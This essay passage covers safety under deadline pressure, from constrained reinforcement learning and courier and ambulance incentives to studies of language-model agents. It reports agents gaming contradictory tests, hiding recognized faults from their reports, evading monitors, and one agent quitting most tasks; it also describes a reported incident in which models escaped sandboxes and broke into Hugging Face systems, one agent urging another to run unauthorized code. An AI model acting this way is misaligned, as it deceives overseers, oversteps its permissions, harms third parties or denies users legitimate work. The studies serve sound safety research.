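A learning program can follow a safety constraint through constrained training. It maximizes expected reward, $J_R$, while keeping expected harm, $J_C$, at or below a limit, $b$. A common method gives harm a price, $\lambda$, called a multiplier. The program maximizes

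$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - b),$$

and after each round of training the price changes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - b)\big),$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the change. If the program does more harm than the limit allows, the price rises. If it does less, the price falls. The designer chooses a limit that people can understand, such as crashes per million miles, and the training finds the penalty that enforces it.

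An exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares two policies under a limit on harm. The first gets a reward of 90 and causes 12 units of harm, while the second gets 70 and causes 5. Ordinary training selects the first, but a limit of 8 units permits only the second. The multiplier makes the second policy score higher once the penalty per unit of harm exceeds 20/7, or about 2.86.

If the price starts at zero and $\eta$ is 0.1, the program uses the harmful policy for eight rounds before the price is high enough to make it switch. It then uses the safer policy for two rounds, the price falls, and it switches back. Over many rounds it uses the harmful policy about 43 percent of the time, and the average harm is 8, exactly at the limit. Real programs can usually find policies between these extremes, and designers can damp the swings. Still, if training takes place on real roads, people get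 hurt while the program learns the price.

A limit on average harm can also allow danger in the last few minutes. In the driving example, rushing added a 1-in-10,000 chance of a crash. Suppose a designer allows an average added risk of 1 in 100,000 per trip. A program can meet this limit by driving carefully on nine trips out of ten and rushing on the tenth. It will rush on the trips where it gains the most from speed, those with about six minutes left. On those trips, a pedestrian who crosses in front of it faces ten times the average added risk.

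*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) draws the same distinction for reaching a goal. In two of its tests, a standard method with a multiplier has to succeed at least 95 percent of the time, averaged over its starting positions. A program could meet that requirement while always failing from a few of those positions. For a courier, these would be the orders that start late.

Recent research has tightened the limit in several ways:

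| Approach | What the limit covers | What it can still permit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policies throughout training | Expected harm from every policy the program tries | A single very harmful trip |
| A limit on ever becoming unsafe | The chance that a trip contains any unsafe moment | Danger concentrated in a few kinds of trip |
| A limit for each step | The harm of each action | Several small harms, or a looser limit near the end |
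| A separate multiplier for each situation | Harm in each situation, including a late one | Mistakes in situations it has rarely met |

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the first approach. It proves that, with high probability, every policy selected during training keeps expected harm within the limit. That addresses the eight harmful rounds in the example, but it doesn't guarantee that each trip stays within the limit.

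*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests its method on humanoid and flying robots, limits the chance that an agent ever becomes unsafe during an episode. If an episode has $T + 1$ steps and $\delta$ is the greatest acceptable chance, each unsafe step adds $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to a total and each safe step subtracts $\delta/(T+1)$. Keeping the expected total at or below zero keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below $\delta$, so the chance of at least one unsafe step is also at most $\delta$. The proof is exact only without discounting, because discounting makes later unsafe steps count for less. The paper corrects for this with slightly stricter step values, which matters for deadlines because the incentive to act unsafely is strongest late in the episode.

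*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the harm budget for a whole episode into a limit on each action, using the budget and time that remain. Simply dividing the remaining budget by the remaining steps would allow the most harm per step near the deadline if the agent had left budget unused. With a budget of 1 unit of harm for 100 steps, each step may cause 0.01 units at the start, but if the agent causes none in the first 90 steps, each of the last ten may cause 0.1. A fixed maximum for each step would prevent this.

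The multiplier can also vary by state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to set it, and reports policies that perform well while staying within their limits. If the state includes the time left, the penalty for harm can rise when the deadline gives the agent more reason to cause it.

### Give safety strict priority

Under a strict priority, the agent first discards every action that breaks a safety rule and then chooses the fastest of those that remain. Making speed more valuable changes only the second step. In the six-minute example, the driver drives carefully however large the late fee is, and gives up the $1.60 that hurrying would have saved.

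One such rule, from the exercises in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concerns a safety margin $h$, which could be the distance to the nearest obstacle beyond some minimum. The next margin has to satisfy

$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1 - \kappa)\,h_{\text{now}}.$$

With a margin of 0.5 and $\kappa = 0.2$, the next margin must be at least 0.4, so the agent can approach danger only gradually. The rule is the same no matter how much time is left.

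A program can also learn which actions to discard. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) trains it to predict whether an action will ever lead to a violation, instead of adding up future harm. A yes-or-no prediction is easier to learn and suits rules that the agent must never break. But the program will sometimes predict wrongly, so how strictly it enforces the priority depends on how accurate its predictions are.

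A rule can't require zero risk, because even a careful drive might end in a crash, and a car that had to minimize risk before anything else would stay parked. A rule that puts safety strictly before speed therefore has to prohibit specific acts, such as running red lights, or set a level of risk below which the car may consider speed. Setting that level still means trading time against harm, but the designer does it once, when no delivery is running late.

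One sentence in the prompt can sometimes be enough to tell a language-model agent which requirement takes priority. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification. The prompt said that a task counted as accepted when all tests passed, so an honest agent couldn't succeed. Three of the five models in the main experiment cheated in 65 to 86 percent of their attempts, and two Claude models never did. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it, no agent cheated in 280 attempts across seven models.

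A more general instruction had much less effect in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. A rule about producing valid results reduced cheating by only about 6 percentage points, from a rate above 50 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more with the rule than without it. The difference may be that Ozer and Nti's sentence specified the exact conflict and which side should take priority. For a deadline, the equivalent would be "If you can't finish safely in time, finish late and report the delay." Unlike pressure isolation, this lets the agent know how much time it has. None of these studies tested such a sentence with a deadline, so a designer should test it before relying on it.

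### Let the agent ask for more time or stop

A driver who can't lawfully arrive on time needs an alternative to rushing or paying the full penalty, so the company could sell extensions. Rushing costs the driver in the example at least $0.50 in crash risk, so a 40-cent extension is always a better choice if it is long enough. Under the $3 cutoff, the driver would ask for one only when the chance of arriving late by driving carefully was above about 13 percent, which happens when roughly eight minutes or fewer remain. On ordinary trips, the driver would still have a reason to meet the original deadline.

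A late penalty works because the driver fears a crash. A program that loses nothing by crashing would rush, since with eight minutes left, driving fast leaves it with an expected late penalty of only about $0.02. The program needs a limit on harm as well as the option to miss the deadline.

Contractors can also choose their own deadline before work starts. California has awarded some highway contracts based on both the price and the number of days each bidder offers. Bajari and Lewis (2009), in *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, estimated that this policy was worth $359 million to commuters after subtracting the contractors' costs, or 6.8 percent of the contracts' value, and that the best design would have been worth $1.52 billion. They also report that inspectors found no more quality violations under these contracts than under ordinary ones. But bidders may promise too few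 days in order to win the job, so competition can remove the slack that choosing a deadline was meant to provide.

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 let language-model agents opt out of tasks they couldn't complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing programming problems to contradict the instructions, so any agent that passed must have cheated. When agents could flag the problem for a person and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of problems fell from 54 to 9 percent, and o3's fell from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Having this option made agents only slightly worse at the original, solvable problems.

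*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested eight models on nine problems with faulty tests. Some could report the fault to an independent authority, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both, which separated the effect of the reporting channel from that of the policy.

| What the agent had | Share of attempts with cheating |
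|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6 percent |
| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9 percent |
| A reporting tool | 15.0 percent |
| A written policy | 9.7 percent |
| A reporting tool and a written policy | 5.3 percent |

With both measures, six of the eight models never cheated. The agents solved about as many problems as before (52.5 percent, compared with 50.6), so they weren't simply giving up. But Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often with either measure alone than with neither. Gomez cautions that nine problems are too few to be sure the result applies to other faulty tests.

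The wording of an exit matters as well as its existence. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 144 risky scenarios and scored safety from 0 to 3. Telling agents they could quit raised the average score by 0.17. Telling them they must quit when they couldn't rule out harm raised it by 0.40 and reduced helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet more than doubled its safety score but quit 72 percent of the tasks. That may have been sensible in scenarios designed to be ambiguous and dangerous, but an employer would not want an assistant that abandoned most of its ordinary work.

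An agent also has to recognize in time that it should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version the agent should complete and a nearly identical one it should not. The best model handled both versions correctly in only 59.5 percent of pairs. Some agents canceled a flight, found they couldn't book another, and only then told the user there was a problem. A deadline that rewards acting before checking makes this more likely. The designer should require the agent to check that the whole task is possible before it takes any step it can't undo.

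Other agents can make an option to abort less effective. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), cheating spread among the agents even though every agent could write "ABORT" and explain why the task was impossible.

A serious incident in July 2026 involved both impossible tasks and agents influencing one another. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated computers and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of the causes. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

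More time would probably have made this worse, because OpenAI found that the longer the main model worked, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and reach the message board. An extension helps an agent that can finish safely but slowly. If the task is impossible, the agent needs a time limit that ends the work without penalizing failure.

OpenAI also describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. An agent should therefore accept a deadline only from someone with the authority to set it, not from a message it happens to find.

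The exit tests provide good evidence that exits reduce cheating on impossible tasks. But none of them varied how much time the agents had, so the effect of exits on agents that are merely running late is unknown.

### Charge the party that can add staff

Whoever pays the late fee should have safe ways to save time. A store that pays $3 on 10 percent of 200 orders loses $60 in an evening, enough to pay for about three hours of extra kitchen help. The store can also shrink its delivery zone. At 30 miles an hour, cutting the longest trip from two miles to one saves two minutes, more than the driver in the example gained by speeding.

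Lewis and Bajari mention that highway contractors can respond to late charges with larger crews, rush orders for materials and work around the clock. England's four-hour target likewise penalized hospitals, which could respond by freeing up beds.

A company that pays the late fee itself can still put pressure on its couriers. Domino's franchisees paid for late pizzas, but some stores still embarrassed slow drivers, and delivery apps can stop sending work to a slow courier. A ban on deducting late fees from wages therefore also has to stop the company from basing ratings, bonuses or suspensions on lateness. The company could still judge couriers on things they control, such as whether they collected the right order.

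### Measure harm as closely as lateness

A company knows within seconds when an order is late, but it may take months to notice that its drivers are crashing more often. A fleet that has one crash in every 10,000 trips would average only ten in 100,000 trips, and chance alone would often move that number by three or more. The company needs measures that reveal a change sooner, such as red-light violations, speeding and hard braking. *Driving the ambulance*, a review of research on ambulance crews, links harsh braking and excessive speed to a higher risk of crashes.

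These measures can become targets too. Suzhou's police deduct points from riders for traffic violations and add points for riding lawfully, according to 紫牛新闻. Riders can also earn points by volunteering or reporting broken traffic equipment. If the points are interchangeable, a rider could make up for running a red light by reporting a damaged sign. A scoring system should count violations separately so that good deeds can't offset them.

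Language-model agents present a similar difficulty, because their own reports are incomplete. In Ozer and Nti's main experiment, the three models that cheated appeared from their reasoning to recognize the contradictory test in 95 percent of attempts, but they clearly disclosed it in only 27 percent. Monitoring helps, though less with complex work. In *ImpossibleBench*, language models that checked for cheating caught 86 to 89 percent of it on simpler problems and 42 to 65 percent on larger software projects. A reporting tool can help further. In Gomez's experiment, the share of attempts in which somebody would have learned of a fault was about 10 percentage points higher with monitoring and a reporting tool than with monitoring alone.

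### When delay itself does harm

For an ambulance, lateness can injure the person the deadline is meant to help. The designer then has to compare two harms. Hurrying is worthwhile when

$$v \cdot \Delta t > \Delta q \cdot H,$$

where $v$ is the harm that each saved minute prevents, $\Delta t$ is the number of minutes saved, $\Delta q$ is the added chance of a crash and $H$ is the harm a crash does to everyone involved. The driver's private calculation counted only part of $H$, and this one counts all of it.

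The result depends heavily on who benefits, as with stroke patients. Wham and colleagues cite research in which each minute saved before a thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from the brain, gave patients about another week of independent life. If the 2.7 minutes saved by sirens all reach the patient, they are worth 2.7 weeks. If a crash costs the people involved a total of five years of independence, sirens are worthwhile for this patient as long as they add less than about a 1-in-100 chance of a crash.

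But only about 6 percent of the patients in the study had the procedure. If the others gain nothing from the saved minutes, the acceptable risk for an average patient falls to about 1 in 1,600. Suppose sirens add one ambulance crash per 10,000 trips. That risk is acceptable if the designer counts only crashes involving the ambulance. Wham and colleagues cite an estimate that traffic disrupted by a passing ambulance produces about five other crashes for every crash involving the ambulance itself. Five more crashes per 10,000 trips would bring the total to six, or about 1 in 1,700, and cancel nearly all the benefit.

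The crash risk and time savings from sirens are both uncertain. Wham and colleagues cite evidence that sirens more than double the rate of ambulance crashes, but *Driving the ambulance* found one study that supported this and another that showed no increase. *Knowledge and Beliefs of EMS Providers toward Lights and Siren Transportation* puts the time saved at less than one minute to almost four.

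In the stroke study, patients who traveled with sirens did not leave the hospital in better condition than those who traveled without them, after adjustment for how ill they were. They also didn't receive clot treatment sooner after arrival, though that measure leaves out the time saved on the drive. Crews chose when to use sirens and used them for sicker patients, so the comparison may miss a benefit. Still, it suggests that crews shouldn't use sirens for every suspected stroke.

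An emergency deadline should depend on the patient's condition. A dispatcher could permit sirens when saving a few minutes is likely to change the treatment, and otherwise have the crew call ahead and drive normally. Similarly, the late penalty in a delivery drone's reward function should be steep when the patient is bleeding and close to zero for a routine prescription.

### A checklist

1. Find out what a late minute really costs, and to whom. If the loss grows gradually, the fee should too.
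2. Check that hurrying doesn't pay at any amount of time left, including on trips that are already late.
3. Work out the slack from lawful trips, and leave it for the stage where haste is dangerous.
4. Add back time that the agent spends waiting for safety, and no more than that.
5. Forbid specific dangerous acts outright. For harm that nobody can rule out, set a limit that also holds in the last minutes.
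6. Make it cheap to ask for more time or report that the task is impossible, before the agent does anything it can't undo.
7. Charge whoever controls staffing and distance, and look for ways they pass the pressure on.
8. Count violations and injuries separately from punctuality, and record how much time was left when each one happened.
9. If delay causes injury, count the injuries from haste as well, including those to bystanders.
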